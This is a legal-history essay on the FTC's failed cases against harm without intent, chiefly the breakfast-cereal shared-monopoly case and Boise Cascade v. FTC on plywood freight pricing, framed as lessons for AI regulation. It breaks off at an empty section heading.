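# Regulating Harm Without Intent: The Failed Competition Cases of the 1970s and 1980s and What They Mean for AI Rules

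## Why competition law looks for agreement or purpose

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what businesses may do to escape competition. The main US statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Much of the conduct they forbid involves an agreement or an attempt to gain a monopoly. But when only a few firms sell a product, prices can settle well above cost without any conspiracy, and a practice that a firm adopts for routine administrative reasons can harm competition elsewhere.

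Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 to police unfair competition. Between 1972 and 1984 the agency pursued several cases against harm without intent. Federal appeals courts set aside its orders in three of them, and the agency itself dismissed the largest. People writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI) now face a related difficulty, because AI systems, alone or interacting with each other, can do harm that no developer or user designed or instructed them to do. The old cases show what judges wanted to see before they would let a regulator act on harm alone.

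### The Sherman Act and the gap it left

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts treat these terms as a single requirement of agreement. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) quotes two of the Supreme Court's definitions: "a meeting of minds in an unlawful arrangement" (1946) and "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" (1984). Once a court finds an agreement among competitors to fix prices, it condemns the agreement per se, meaning without asking whether prices rose. The agreement is therefore both the wrongful act and a substitute for proof of harm.

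Section 2 makes it an offence to "monopolize, or attempt to monopolize", and a firm can commit that offence alone. Size alone is not an offence. Courts look for monopoly power together with conduct that won or kept it by some means other than a better product, and for an attempt they look for a specific intent to monopolize. If three firms each hold a third of a market and charge the same high price without ever having communicated, they have made no agreement that would violate Section 1, and none of them is a monopolist under Section 2.

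Congress had other worries in 1914, though some bear on this gap. In 1911 the Supreme Court had ruled in the Standard Oil case that the Sherman Act reached only unreasonable restraints of trade, a reading that became known as the rule of reason. The next day Senator Francis Newlands of Nevada asked his colleagues whether they would let the whole subject pass to the courts, and proposed an administrative tribunal instead. A Senate committee complained in a 1913 report, written mainly by Senator Albert Cummins of Iowa, that under the new rule "the court does not administer the law, but makes the law".

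The first bills for a trade commission gave it little more than power to collect reports and give advice. The Senate committee then added a ban on "unfair competition" and chose to leave the term undefined. Its reason came from a manufacturers' lobbyist, who had pointed out that if Congress wrote twenty unfair practices into law "it would be quite possible to invent others". Senator James Reed objected that "unfair competition" already had a narrow meaning in the common law, namely passing off one's own goods as somebody else's. Senator Henry Hollis suggested parting the two words with "some word that will not do them any harm". That is how Section 5 came to forbid "unfair methods of competition", and President Wilson signed it on September 26, 1914. (In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", to protect consumers directly.)

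Congress objected to a vague judicial standard but responded with a vaguer one, as Cummins admitted on the Senate floor. Averitt (1980), then an FTC attorney, argues persuasively in *The Meaning of "Unfair Methods of Competition" in Section 5* that legislators cared less about vagueness than about who would apply the standard, and that they wanted a law that could stop a practice before an industry was close to monopoly. Section 5 does not mention agreement or purpose. When the FTC relies on this breadth to challenge conduct that breaks no other antitrust law, the charge is called a standalone Section 5 claim.

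The case FTC lawyers could cite for such claims was FTC v. Cement Institute (1948). Seventy-four cement companies had quoted delivered prices by a common formula, so a buyer in any given place got the same quote from all of them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order and said that conduct, whether individual or concerted, could fall short of a Sherman Act violation and still be an unfair method of competition. The cement companies had acted together, so the Court did not need its remark about individual conduct to decide the case, but the remark was promising for the FTC.

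### How an FTC case ran

The main steps of the procedure have stayed the same since the 1970s, and FTC (2025) describes them in a memo on the agency's powers. When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a firm is breaking the law, they issue a complaint. Staff lawyers known as complaint counsel then prosecute the case before an administrative law judge, who hears witnesses much as a trial judge would and writes an initial decision. Either side may appeal to the full Commission, which makes its own findings and can order the firm to cease and desist.

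Only the firm can take the Commission's decision to a federal court of appeals, and it may choose any circuit where it does business or where it used the practice. If the Commission dismisses its own complaint, complaint counsel cannot appeal.

The order governs future conduct, and a firm that disobeys it pays a penalty. Private parties cannot sue for damages under Section 5. Averitt thought this mattered to how broadly one could read the section, because a vague prohibition is more troubling when firms can owe damages for past conduct.

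On appeal, judges review findings of fact differently from questions of law. Under Section 5, in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title, the Commission's findings of fact, "if supported by evidence, shall be conclusive". Courts apply this as the substantial-evidence standard. They ask whether a reasonable person could have reached the finding on the whole record, including the evidence against it, even if the judges themselves would have found otherwise.

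The meaning of "unfair" is a question of law, which the courts have always decided for themselves, but how much they defer to the Commission has varied. The Supreme Court deferred little in the 1920s, began to treat the Commission's judgment as "of weight" in 1934, and by the 1960s said it deserved "great weight".

These cases were very large. In Cement Institute, the examiner took three years to hear the evidence, which filled about 49,000 pages of testimony and 50,000 pages of exhibits. In January 1980 Averitt reported that the standards of review still generally favoured the Commission. He cautioned, however, that judges could read Section 5 narrowly and so revive the courts' old concern about Congress giving agencies power without a definite standard, even though that doctrine was nearly dead as constitutional law.

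### Tacit collusion, with numbers

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. Prices can stay above the competitive level because every seller expects the others to match any price cut. This is tacit collusion, which courts also call "conscious parallelism".

Suppose two sellers make an identical product at a cost of $6 a unit. A hundred buyers each buy one unit per period from the cheaper seller, and they split evenly when the prices are equal. At a price of $10, each seller serves 50 buyers and earns $200. If one seller cut its price to $9, it would win all 100 buyers for one period and earn $300. Then the rival would match the cut, and each would serve 50 buyers at a margin of $3, earning $150.

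| Period | Profit if the seller stays at $10 | Profit if it cuts to $9 and the rival matches a period later | Running gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $300 | +$100 |
| 2 | $200 | $150 | +$50 |
| 3 | $200 | $150 | $0 |
| 4 | $200 | $150 | −$50 |

The $100 gain is gone after two more periods, and from then on the seller loses money by having cut the price. If the rival can match the cut at once, the seller never gains and earns $150 instead of $200. A seller who sees this does not cut the price.

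The rival could also respond more harshly. Dorner describes a strategy called "grim trigger", in which a firm punishes any price cut by permanently lowering its own price to cost. In the example, the firm that cut its price would lose $200 a period, which would wipe out its gain halfway through the next period.

The same logic applies to price increases. Farrell (2023) writes in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that an oligopolist has a stronger incentive to raise its price if it believes that rivals will follow. Suppose the two sellers both charge $7 and each earns $50 a period. If one raises its price to $10, the other can stay at $7 and earn $100 until the first returns to $7, or it can also charge $10 and earn $200 for as long as the price holds. It therefore matches the increase, without any communication between the two.

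Cutting the price is more profitable when there are more sellers. With ten sellers at $10, each serves ten buyers and earns $40. A seller that cuts its price to $9 and takes the whole market for one period earns $300, which is $260 more. Once the others match, it earns $30, only $10 less than before the cut, so the losses take 26 periods to cancel the gain. The cutter also gains more if its price is secret or its rivals respond slowly. In the two-seller market, a firm that hides its $9 price for five periods is $500 ahead before any retaliation starts.

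Buyers in the two-seller market pay $400 a period more than the goods cost to make, and they would pay exactly the same if the sellers had agreed to charge $10. In most real markets, the high price would also lead some customers to settle for a poorer substitute, a loss to them that no seller gains. Agreeing on the price violates Section 1, but on the usual reading there is no violation without an agreement.

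### Turner and Posner

In the 1960s, two law professors disagreed about whether the law should reach the second situation. Donald Turner of Harvard argued in 1962 that it should not, at least under Section 1. He wrote that oligopoly pricing could be described as "rational individual decisions in the light of relevant economic facts". Any sensible seller considers the facts that affect its profit, and in an oligopoly one of those facts is what its rivals will do next.

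Turner's other argument, which proved more durable, concerned the remedy. Suppose a court finds against the two sellers in the example. Ordering them not to agree would change nothing, because they never agreed. Ordering each to price as though the other would not respond would require them to ignore something they know. An effective order would have to make them lower the price to marginal cost, the cost of the last unit, and the court would then be setting rates like a public-utility regulator. Turner was willing to attack artificial devices, such as industry-wide formulas for delivered prices, because an injunction can simply ban the device. For other cases, he looked to Section 2, and by 1969 he was proposing to break up the more serious and persistent oligopolies.

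Richard Posner replied in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1969 that a small number of sellers does not automatically lead to a high price. He held that "voluntary actions by the sellers" were also needed to produce one. Each firm has to pass up a tempting price cut and trust its rivals to do the same, which is the problem every secret cartel faces. On this view, firms choose tacit collusion, so the law can deter it by punishing that choice, and no judge has to set a price.

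Posner conceded that proof was the hard part. He proposed that courts first ask whether market conditions favored collusion (few sellers, a standard product, slow entry) and then look for market evidence of it, such as unchanging market shares or identical bids.

*Conscious Parallelism and Price Fixing*, a 1985 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, objected that Posner's inquiry would be long, costly and often ambiguous. Its more serious objection was that the approach would be unfair, because firms would become liable for the combined effect of their separate actions when no single firm's conduct was anticompetitive taken alone. The disagreement between Turner and Posner is partly factual. If any profit-seeking firm drifts into restraint, punishing it looks like punishing firms for calculating their own interest, but if restraint takes deliberate effort to sustain, it closely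 resembles a cartel. The two-seller example favours Turner, but it assumes that everyone can see prices and that rivals always match them. Posner's case is strongest where those assumptions fail.

The courts mostly agreed with Turner. The Supreme Court had already held in Theatre Enterprises (1954) that parallel conduct is not in itself an agreement. Plaintiffs must therefore also show a "plus factor", such as evidence that a firm's conduct would have been against its own interest without a deal with its rivals. Page, in *Communication and Concerted Action*, finds the courts "notably vague" about what they are looking for. The terms are also confusing, since a "tacit agreement" is illegal under Section 1 but tacit collusion is not.

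In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, gave the same reason as Turner. He wrote that such pricing was undesirable but that it was "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it. Posner came to accept Turner's view after he became a judge, and observed that Section 1 "does not require sellers to compete". Hylton calls the change between Posner's 1969 article and his 2015 opinion in a case about text-message prices a "virtual volte-face".

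### What "no intent" can mean

When lawyers and economists say that nobody intended a harm, they may mean that there was no agreement or that there was no anticompetitive purpose. The two sellers at $10 know what they are doing and like the result, but they have no agreement because neither has made a commitment to the other. A seller with no anticompetitive purpose might announce its price changes a month ahead because its customers need to plan their budgets. The notice also lets its rival match a price cut before any customers switch, so a cut would gain the seller nothing, though the seller never had that effect in mind.

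Or they may mean that no person decided on the harmful conduct. Dorner describes firms that each let self-learning software set their prices, with an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit. The programs then learn to keep prices high together. Nobody chose the $10, although people chose to use the software.

The FTC's cases of the 1970s and 1980s tested whether it could act against companies without showing an agreement or an anticompetitive purpose. In a forerunner to these cases, the agency proposed a complaint in 1970 against the five largest American tire makers, which together held 99 percent of the market for tires leased to city bus companies. Their leases were much alike. A bus company had to take nearly all its tires from one maker, and if it left, it had to buy the whole stock on hand, which the makers commonly built up before a lease ran out. The FTC alleged no conspiracy,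 only "parallel courses of business behavior".

Schaberg (1971), in *Oligopoly and Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act*, thought precedent supported the agency. In 1948 an appeals court had let it treat each pipe maker's use of a shared pricing formula as an unfair method of competition when each knew the others used it too. But Schaberg could not see what order the agency would issue if it found only parallel behaviour, or how a business facing the same market facts as its rivals could be sure it was obeying the law.

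No court ruled on the question, because the tire makers accepted a consent order in March 1971. The order barred certain lease terms but left five firms with 99 percent of the market. Schaberg expected the companies' lawyers to soon devise equally restrictive terms, and concluded that the government would have to attack the structure of the market.

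## Market structure as the offence: the breakfast cereal case, 1972–1982

In January 1972, ten months after the tire makers settled, the FTC began the challenge to market structure that Schaberg had thought unavoidable. Three of its five commissioners voted to proceed against the largest American makers of ready-to-eat breakfast cereal, and the agency issued its formal complaint on April 26. Everette MacIntyre, one of the two who voted no, predicted "much litigation and little reform".

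The case rested on a theory that lawyers came to call shared monopoly, in which a few firms can together maintain monopoly power without conspiring. The theory appealed partly because it seemed to answer Turner's objection about the remedy. A court that split up the sellers would not have to set their prices, because each of the new, smaller firms would have more to gain from a price cut.

In its extreme form, the theory treats market structure itself as the violation, whatever the firms did to bring it about. Turner and his Harvard colleague Phillip Areeda came close to this position in their 1978 treatise on antitrust law, with what lawyers call a "no-fault" proposal. They argued that persistent monopoly performance, by one firm or a small group, should be enough to justify a break-up, provided that only the government could sue and the break-up would not sacrifice efficiency.

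The FTC's staff conceded that an oligopolistic structure alone did not violate Section 5, and they tried to prove that the cereal makers also had monopoly power and used it. But they relied on the combined effect of the companies' practices on the market, so their case did not require any single practice to be unlawful.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC filed its complaint against Kellogg, General Mills, General Foods (which made the Post brands) and Quaker Oats. In 1969 Kellogg had 45 percent of the market, General Mills 21, General Foods 16 and Quaker 9. The four firms' combined share grew from about 68 percent in 1940 to 90 percent in 1970. The case later continued without Quaker, against three firms with roughly 80 percent of sales.

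According to the complaint, the companies avoided competing on price by following or accepting each other's price increases and limiting coupons, cents-off offers and discounts to grocers. They competed instead through advertising and new products. Between 1950 and 1970 they raised their yearly advertising spending from $26 million to $81 million and marketed about 150 brands, more than half of them introduced after 1960. The FTC called this brand proliferation and said the brands often differed only in trivial ways, such as color and shape.

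Kellogg also ran a service that advised grocers how to divide their cereal shelves among all the makers, largely according to past market shares. The other three companies went along with it, and the FTC charged that the plans protected the four companies' existing shares and squeezed out smaller brands. The agency also listed old acquisitions, including General Foods' 1946 purchase of a Minneapolis competitor's cereal plant. General Foods had dismantled the plant and shipped the equipment to South Africa.

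The economists on the case had to explain why the cereal industry's high profits attracted no newcomers. F. M. Scherer, who headed the FTC's Bureau of Economics in the 1970s and testified in the case, described their reasoning at an FTC conference of the bureau's former directors. Census data showed that cereal had a margin of price over cost of about 54 percent, one of the highest in manufacturing. The usual explanation was that advertising makes buyers loyal to old brands, but the team doubted it. They preferred the economist Richard Schmalensee's idea that the established firms had packed the range of possible cereals so tightly with brands that no profitable gap remained.

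Complaint counsel argued that a cereal maker needed between 3.5 and 5 percent of the market to produce efficiently. If existing brands cover consumers' tastes so closely that a new one can expect about 1 percent, a newcomer would have to launch four or five brands at once, each against several close rivals. It could not count on those rivals to give way, because a firm can cut a cereal's price much more easily than it can turn it into a different cereal. On this account, ordinary product launches create the barrier, even if no firm intended it.

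The Christian Science Monitor's *US drops monopoly case against big cerealmakers* reported that the staff put the overcharge at perhaps 15 percent. Multinational Monitor's *Cereal Companies Move to Kill "Shared Monopoly" Antitrust Suit* (1981) gave a figure of $128 million a year. The two figures agree if yearly sales were about $980 million, a level the market passed between 1970, when it was worth $650 million, and 1981, when it was worth $1.5 billion.

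To end the overcharge, the FTC's lawyers wanted to create five new companies out of the existing three. The firms would have had to sell plants, license their brand names without royalties, and license new brands as well.

### The trial and its end

At the first hearing, in June 1972, Judge Hinkes asked whether words such as "collectively" in the complaint meant a conspiracy. The staff lawyer, Robert Liedquist, said that they did not, and that the companies "did not meet together". The staff kept to this position through the opening months of the case. Despite the companies' objections, Hinkes later admitted evidence of a tacit conspiracy. By 1980 the staff were arguing that the firms had conspired "in the most traditional antitrust sense", and a paper they filed at the end did not use the words "shared monopoly". They presumably changed their argument because a tacit conspiracy to monopolize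 was already illegal and a shared monopoly might not be.

Alvin Berman, the administrative law judge who took over from Hinkes, dismissed the complaint on September 1, 1981. He held that the FTC had never charged a conspiracy, but he considered both theories and found that the staff had proved neither. He found no coordination of prices and no proof of monopoly profits. He saw the launch of so many new brands as intense competition, and the staff's own experts had conceded that launching them was "not in itself unlawful".

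Berman's findings on vitamins show how he weighed parallel conduct. The staff claimed that the companies had used two trade association meetings in the summer of 1970 to agree on how far to fortify their cereals. Berman found no evidence of an agreement. A White House conference had just recommended fortification, General Mills learned of its rivals' fortified cereals when they reached the shops, and Kellogg lost sales because it did not fortify Corn Flakes until September 1972. He thought the staff had proved only one form of coordination, an exchange of advertising data, which he held lawful.

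Berman accepted that the record showed no strong price competition. He treated this as a lawful choice, since any rival can match a price cut but not a successful new product. He declined to say what evidence of structure, conduct and performance would amount to an illegal shared monopoly, because he thought the staff had not produced such evidence.

The staff filed notice of an appeal to the full Commission. In December 1981 the director of the Bureau of Competition, the office that had run the case, withdrew the appeal, arguing that the theory was "an unwarranted expansion of the law". The commissioners asked the trial lawyers for their own views, then declined on January 15, 1982 to hear the appeal. They dismissed the complaint with prejudice, so that the agency could not bring it again, and vacated Berman's entire decision. Commissioner Patricia Bailey wrote that she wanted the decision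 to have no value as precedent.

No court ever ruled on the theory, because only the companies could have gone to court, and they had won. The closest a court came was in a 1976 subpoena dispute, when appeals judges noted in passing that the FTC had not alleged a conspiracy. No opinion on the merits survives at the FTC either.

### Proof, time, remedy and politics

Berman dismissed the case for lack of proof, but the Commission ended it for other reasons. Commissioner David Clanton asked whether there was any basis for an order even if the facts were close to what the staff claimed. Bailey assumed for the sake of argument that the firms had done what the staff alleged and shared monopoly power. She noted that the staff disputed the judge's method of measuring profits, and that only an appeal could settle the point. So it remains open whether the staff had proved their facts.

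Both commissioners objected to the remedy. Bailey described the plan as carving new companies "from the hides of existing ones", and noted that one of the staff's own experts had warned that it might have the opposite result. Clanton would not break up an industry without collusion or clearly predatory behaviour, because a mistake would do too much harm. He also considered milder orders. The Commission could not limit new brands without separating good ones from bad. A ban on shelf plans seemed feasible, but Schmalensee himself had written that the plans probably did little to deter entry. Forcing the companies to make store-brand cereal would need constant supervision. Nor could the Commission order them to offer discounts, since it "cannot mandate respondents to compete".

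The structural remedy was supposed to avoid Turner's problem but met it again, because it required more confidence in the evidence than two commissioners thought such a case could provide. Michael Pertschuk, who dissented, believed that careful study could identify the industries worth restructuring and that the obstacle was political.

Scherer recalls that when Kellogg hired a new lawyer, Fred Furth, Furth decided to win the case "in the press and on Capitol Hill". Schmalensee's theory made this easy, since a newspaper could report that the government was suing companies for offering housewives too much choice. In 1979 the grain millers' union joined the proceeding to argue that a break-up would lead to job losses. The FTC also made enemies with a separate plan to restrict television advertising to children. Dave Malone, one of the trial lawyers, told his team that the advertising plan would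 kill the cereal case.

The companies gained most from a dispute about the first judge. Hinkes was due to retire in 1978 with about nine-tenths of the record complete, and the Commission offered him a contract to finish the case. The companies called this an "unlawful employment contract" that had compromised the judge, and demanded a retrial or a dismissal, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Cereal producers counterattack* reported in April 1980. Pertschuk saw no serious impropriety and thought the complaint was tactical, but it gave Congress a reason to act. On June 24, 1981 a House appropriations subcommittee voted to suspend funding for the case pending an investigation. A bill pending in both houses would also have barred the FTC from deciding any shared-monopoly case until Congress had established that the offence existed and defined it. Its House sponsor, Howard Wolpe, represented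 Battle Creek, Michigan, where Kellogg had its headquarters.

Jimmy Carter had promised during the 1980 campaign to stop the case, so Time's *The FTC drops its effort to crunch the Big Three cereal makers* oversimplified when it took the outcome as another example of the Reagan administration's antitrust policy. But Bailey expressly cited the hostility of Congress as a reason for her vote. She thought an agency could restructure an industry only with a clear signal from the legislature, and the signals she saw were "quite to the contrary".

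The length of the case mattered mostly because it gave the other problems time to build up. The FTC finished presenting its evidence in January 1977, nearly five years after the complaint, and a Commission lawyer guessed in 1980 that the case might not end until 1986. By 1982 none of the three commissioners who had voted for the case was still in office. A faster case might have reached a court before Congress turned against it, though it would still have needed judges willing to order the break-up. Judging by the commissioners' statements, the proposed break-up appears to be the most basic reason the case failed, and Clanton would have refused to order it in any political climate.

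### Oil, and the attempts to change the law

The FTC was pursuing a second large structural case at the same time. On July 18, 1973, it charged Exxon, Texaco, Gulf, Mobil, Shell, Atlantic Richfield and the Standard Oil companies of California and Indiana with, among other things, keeping prices artificially high in the production and refining of petroleum. Multinational Monitor's *Reagan Administration Abandoning Giant Antitrust Case Against Big-Oil Eight* (1981) blamed the case's collapse on lax enforcement and stalling by the companies' lawyers.

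The case also appears to have been weak on the facts. Darius Gaskins, who succeeded Scherer as the FTC's chief economist, recalled at the same conference that he thought the case "a mess" and convened about ten energy experts to review it. Within two months they reported that the agency would never win. They saw a possible problem in access to pipelines, but the complaint did not target that. *Failed Expectations* (Kovacic, 1989) reports that after eight years of preparation both sides agreed the exchange of documents would take at least several more years. The FTC had spent over $13 million by early 1979, and it dismissed the complaint in 1981.

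Kovacic counts the cereal case as part of the government's 1969–1982 campaign against dominant firms, and writes that no litigation programme of that size had ever "yielded such disappointing results". The FTC had done better with Xerox, which agreed in 1975 to license its copier patents cheaply to anyone. Scherer credits that settlement with letting Japanese makers into the market. But Xerox was a single dominant firm with identifiable patents, and the cereal industry had no comparable asset to open to competitors.

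Reformers meanwhile asked Congress to write the structural offence into law. In 1968 a White House task force under Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, proposed a statute covering large markets where four or fewer firms had held 70 percent of sales for most of a decade. It would have let the government reduce those firms' market shares until none exceeded 12 percent. Under that cap, the cereal market would have needed at least nine companies, and Kellogg would have lost nearly three-quarters of its share.

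Senator Philip Hart of Michigan introduced a broader bill in 1972 and again in 1973. It presumed monopoly power where four or fewer firms made half the sales in a market, where a company's after-tax profits stayed above 15 percent of its net worth for five consecutive years, or where firms had not seriously competed on price for three years. A company could defend itself by pointing to its patents or to economies of scale. A national commission on the antitrust laws, appointed by President Carter, made the last effort. The FTC urged the commission in February 1978 to support legislation against some monopolies, but the commission's January 1979 report left the idea for Congress to study.

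Congress enacted none of these, and Hart's bill never came to a vote. One difficulty was that a rule based on market shares would also have caught the makers of cars, aircraft, aluminium and steel, which had many workers and home-state legislators to defend them. The economic case was also becoming less secure. In the early 1970s Harold Demsetz and others argued that firms may grow large because they are more efficient, in which case high profits in concentrated markets are no sign of collusion and a break-up would raise costs. Joseph Brodley, a law professor, had warned in 1967 that any sizeable attack on existing concentration would run into "congressional stormwaters". He suspected that a pragmatic country would not rearrange its industries because of an economic theory, however sound. By 1981 a bill to stop the FTC had momentum instead.

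### Cereal prices after the case

Scherer thinks the case held cereal prices down for about five years while it was pending. He points out that cereal prices rose by 71 percent between 1983 and 1991, while consumer prices overall rose by about 37 percent. He was a witness for the losing side, and costs may have changed too, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself.

Reimer and Connor (2002), in *Market Conduct in the U.S. Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, tried to test the idea properly. They used national supermarket data on twelve children's cereals from four companies to compare 1975–1980, when the case was running, with 1982–1990. For each brand they estimated the price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales would fall if the price rose by 1 percent. They did this for a brand acting alone, for a brand whose rivals respond as they actually did, and for all twelve brands moving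 their prices together as a cartel would. A seller can charge more when buyers react less to a price rise, and in the model the profit-maximising margin is one divided by the size of the elasticity.

| Fruity Pebbles | 1975–1980 | 1982–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity if the brand acts alone | −2.74 | −5.39 |
| Elasticity given rivals' actual responses | −9.89 | −6.42 |
| Elasticity if all twelve brands move together | −0.80 | −0.87 |
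| Margin implied by the second row | 10% | 16% |
| Share of full cartel power achieved (third row ÷ second) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

During the case, rivals' responses made it much harder for Fruity Pebbles to raise its price. Afterwards those responses made little difference, so the brand gained market power even though its buyers had become more willing to switch. Reimer and Connor found that total market power rose for eight of the twelve brands, and concluded that coordination had grown enough to outweigh a general loss of brand loyalty.

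The evidence is weaker than "eight of twelve" suggests. Six of the brands have at least one index value that should be impossible, in most cases because the estimates imply that raising a price would increase sales. Three of the eight increases start from such a value. Among the six brands with usable values in both periods, the index rose for five and barely changed for one, which still favours the hypothesis, but six brands is a very small sample. The brands' prices moved almost together, with a typical correlation of 0.96, so the model could barely distinguish one firm's response from another's. It also left out costs, advertising and new cereals. There was no comparison industry, so the study could not separate the effect of the case ending from that of other changes around 1981. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

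Economists disagree about whether the cereal makers coordinated at all. Nevo, in *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* (2001), attributed most of the high margins to distinctive products and to each firm's ownership of many brands, which would mean that collusion contributed little. Reimer (2004), a revision of an earlier study, estimated that cooperation added 2.5 percentage points to margins, about 43 percent of what a perfect cartel could have added.

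The closest thing to a judicial test was a merger case over General Foods' 1993 purchase of Nabisco's cereals. In *State v. Kraft General Foods* (1995), a federal judge in New York found no evidence that cereal makers punished competitors or could do so, and let the purchase stand. Michel and Weiergraeber (2018), in *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the RTE Cereal Industry*, estimate that price coordination existed before the merger, grew stronger after it and later broke down completely. In 1995 and 1996 two members of Congress, Samuel Gejdenson and Charles Schumer, publicly pressed the companies to lower prices. Cotterill, in *Jawboning Cereal*, judges the campaign a success and recommends such pressure for concentrated industries that antitrust law may be unable to reach.

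## Proof of effect: the plywood case, Boise Cascade v. FTC (1980)

Unlike the cereal case, the FTC's case against five makers of southern plywood reached an appeals court. It concerned a single practice, a formula for charging freight, which Turner thought was the kind of thing an order could ban. The FTC had no evidence that the companies had openly agreed to use the formula, so it argued that the formula kept prices up. In *Boise Cascade Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the Ninth Circuit required proof that it did.

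### West Coast freight

Until 1947, mills in Washington and Oregon made all American plywood, using Douglas fir. They quoted a delivered price, which was an index price for the plywood plus rail freight from the West Coast. By 1963 manufacturers had learned to make plywood from southern pine as well. Western mills were still the main suppliers, even in the South, and buyers thought pine inferior. The new southern mills therefore used the western pricing method but charged slightly less. Their prices included freight from Oregon even though the plywood was made in the South, and they were still pricing this way in 1974, when the South made 32 percent of the country's plywood.

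Suppose the index price for a load is $200 and rail freight from Oregon to a buyer in Georgia is $40. The buyer pays $240, even if the plywood comes from a nearby mill and the real freight is $12. In that case, the buyer has paid $28 for transport that never took place. Lawyers call this phantom freight, and the plywood companies called it "pick-up". Shipping from a second southern mill, farther away, costs $25.

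| | Nearby mill | More distant mill |
|---|---|---|
| Real freight to the buyer | $12 | $25 |
| Delivered price at $200 plus real freight | $212 | $225 |
| Delivered price at $200 plus West Coast freight | $240 | $240 |
| Phantom freight | $28 | $15 |

When both mills charge real freight, the nearby mill is $13 cheaper, and the more distant mill has to cut its price to get the order. When both charge West Coast freight, their quotations are the same. The nearby mill keeps its advantage as profit and need not share it with the buyer. The FTC's theory was that the formula removed freight from the bargaining.

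The companies said that West Coast freight was only a way of stating a price that competition had already set, and the judges found this plausible. If the FTC made the nearby mill quote real freight, the mill could raise its index price from $200 to $228, and the buyer would still pay $240. Similarly, a mill that wanted to sell at $212 could keep quoting West Coast freight and cut its index price to $172.

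The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it holds only if the mills could keep the price at $240 without the formula. To reproduce the old prices, the nearby mill would need an index price of $228 and the distant one $215, and both would need different figures for a buyer in the next state. With the formula, every seller could start from one published index price and one freight table. The form of the quotation makes no difference if rivalry among the mills sets the price, but if the mills avoid undercutting each other, a shared formula makes that easier, and the index price might rise by less than $28 once the formula is removed. The dispute therefore depended on evidence about actual prices.

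### Triangle Conduit and the retreat of 1949

The FTC had successfully challenged similar formulas before. The best-known early one was the steel industry's "Pittsburgh plus", under which a Chicago buyer of Chicago steel paid the Pittsburgh price plus rail freight from Pittsburgh. Pittsburgh was the basing point, the place from which every seller calculated freight. The cement companies used many basing points, with the same result.

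The cement companies also worked to enforce the system. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in Cement Institute, they boycotted dealers who persisted in selling cheaper foreign cement, and they distributed freight books so that everyone would add the same freight charge. When a producer cut prices, the others could declare its plant a basing point against its will and drive down the price there. One such producer's base price fell from $1.45 a barrel to 75 cents. It gave in within six weeks, and the price later rose to $1.75. Thousands of sealed bids to public agencies matched to a fraction of a penny.

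On May 12, 1948, a few weeks after that decision, the Seventh Circuit went further in *Triangle Conduit & Cable Co. v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1948). Fourteen companies made steel conduit, the pipe that carries a building's electrical wiring. They quoted a base price at Pittsburgh or Chicago plus rail freight, and when the Navy asked for a million feet of conduit, seven of them submitted bids that matched to the hundredth of a cent. The FTC charged conspiracy in one count and, in the other, only the knowing use of a shared formula, the theory that Schaberg later cited in discussing the tire makers. The court upheld both counts, relying for the second on the Supreme Court's remark about individual conduct. The Supreme Court split evenly on the appeal in 1949, which left the ruling in place but gave it no wider authority.

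The second count was the FTC's best precedent for acting against parallel conduct alone, and it alarmed businesses far outside the conduit trade. Many of them used delivered pricing, some through practices half a century old. Herbert, in *Delivered Pricing as Conspiracy and as Discrimination*, reported that businessmen asked only for certainty about "the rules of the game". Six days after the ruling, Senator Homer Capehart introduced a resolution for an inquiry (Latham, 1950, *The Politics of Basing Point Legislation*). In October 1948 the FTC told its staff that a seller could lawfully absorb freight, which means charging a distant customer less for transport than it really cost in order to meet a local rival's price. But it still held that an industry's knowing use of a common basing-point formula could violate Section 5.

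The FTC gave up that position the next year. Most of the commissioners told a Senate subcommittee in writing that Cement Institute and Triangle Conduit applied only to "conspiracy situations". The subcommittee's 1949 report concluded that the agency seemed to have "written off" the theory of conscious parallel action. Mead (1950), an FTC commissioner, told senators about a pending case in which some twenty chain makers were charged with having "combined and conspired". The same year, the agency dismissed a delivered-pricing case because its staff had not proved concerted action.

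Congress passed a bill to protect independent delivered pricing, but President Truman vetoed it on June 16, 1950. He said that the law already placed "no bar to freight absorption or delivered prices as such" (Truman Library, 1950). He also objected to a change in the test for price discrimination, which asked whether its effect "may be" to reduce competition. The bill would have required that competition "will be" reduced, and courts might have read those words to require proof that the damage was already happening or was certain to follow. The veto kept the new wording out of the statute, but thirty years later the FTC faced a similar demand for proof in the plywood case, under Section 5.

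### What the court required

The plywood decision was the FTC's first since Triangle Conduit to rest on conscious parallelism. The companies argued that the commissioners' 1949 sworn statements bound the agency, or at least that it had to explain its change of position. The judges decided neither point, but they recounted the history at length, and it plainly influenced them.

The Ninth Circuit held that without evidence of an overt agreement to use a pricing system to avoid price competition, the FTC must show that the system "actually had the effect of fixing or stabilizing prices", not just that competitors used it in parallel.

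The agency offered two ways around this requirement. The first was to treat an industry-wide artificial price formula as illegal per se, as courts treat price-fixing agreements. The judges answered that the per se rule exists because agreements to fix prices are inherently dangerous. Applying it to the plywood makers would assume what was in dispute, that the formula was a restraint and not a response to what buyers liked. The second was to rely on the FTC's power to stop a practice early. This was the better argument, because Congress had wanted the agency to have that power. But both sides agreed that West Coast freight had begun as a natural competitive practice. The judges thought that condemning it merely because it was widespread would blur "the distinction between guilty and innocent commercial behavior".

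The judges expressly left open whether conscious parallelism "might ever support" a Section 5 violation, even with a proven effect on prices. Other passages are hard to reconcile with this. At one point they wrote that the precedents called for "at least tacit agreement", and at another that the FTC had to find "either collusion or actual effect", which suggests that effect alone would be enough. It is safer to read the decision narrowly, as leaving the question open, because the FTC had not proved an effect and the judges did not need to say what would follow if it had. In the 1984 Ethyl case, the appeals court had to decide how much weight to give the decision.

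### The gaps in the record

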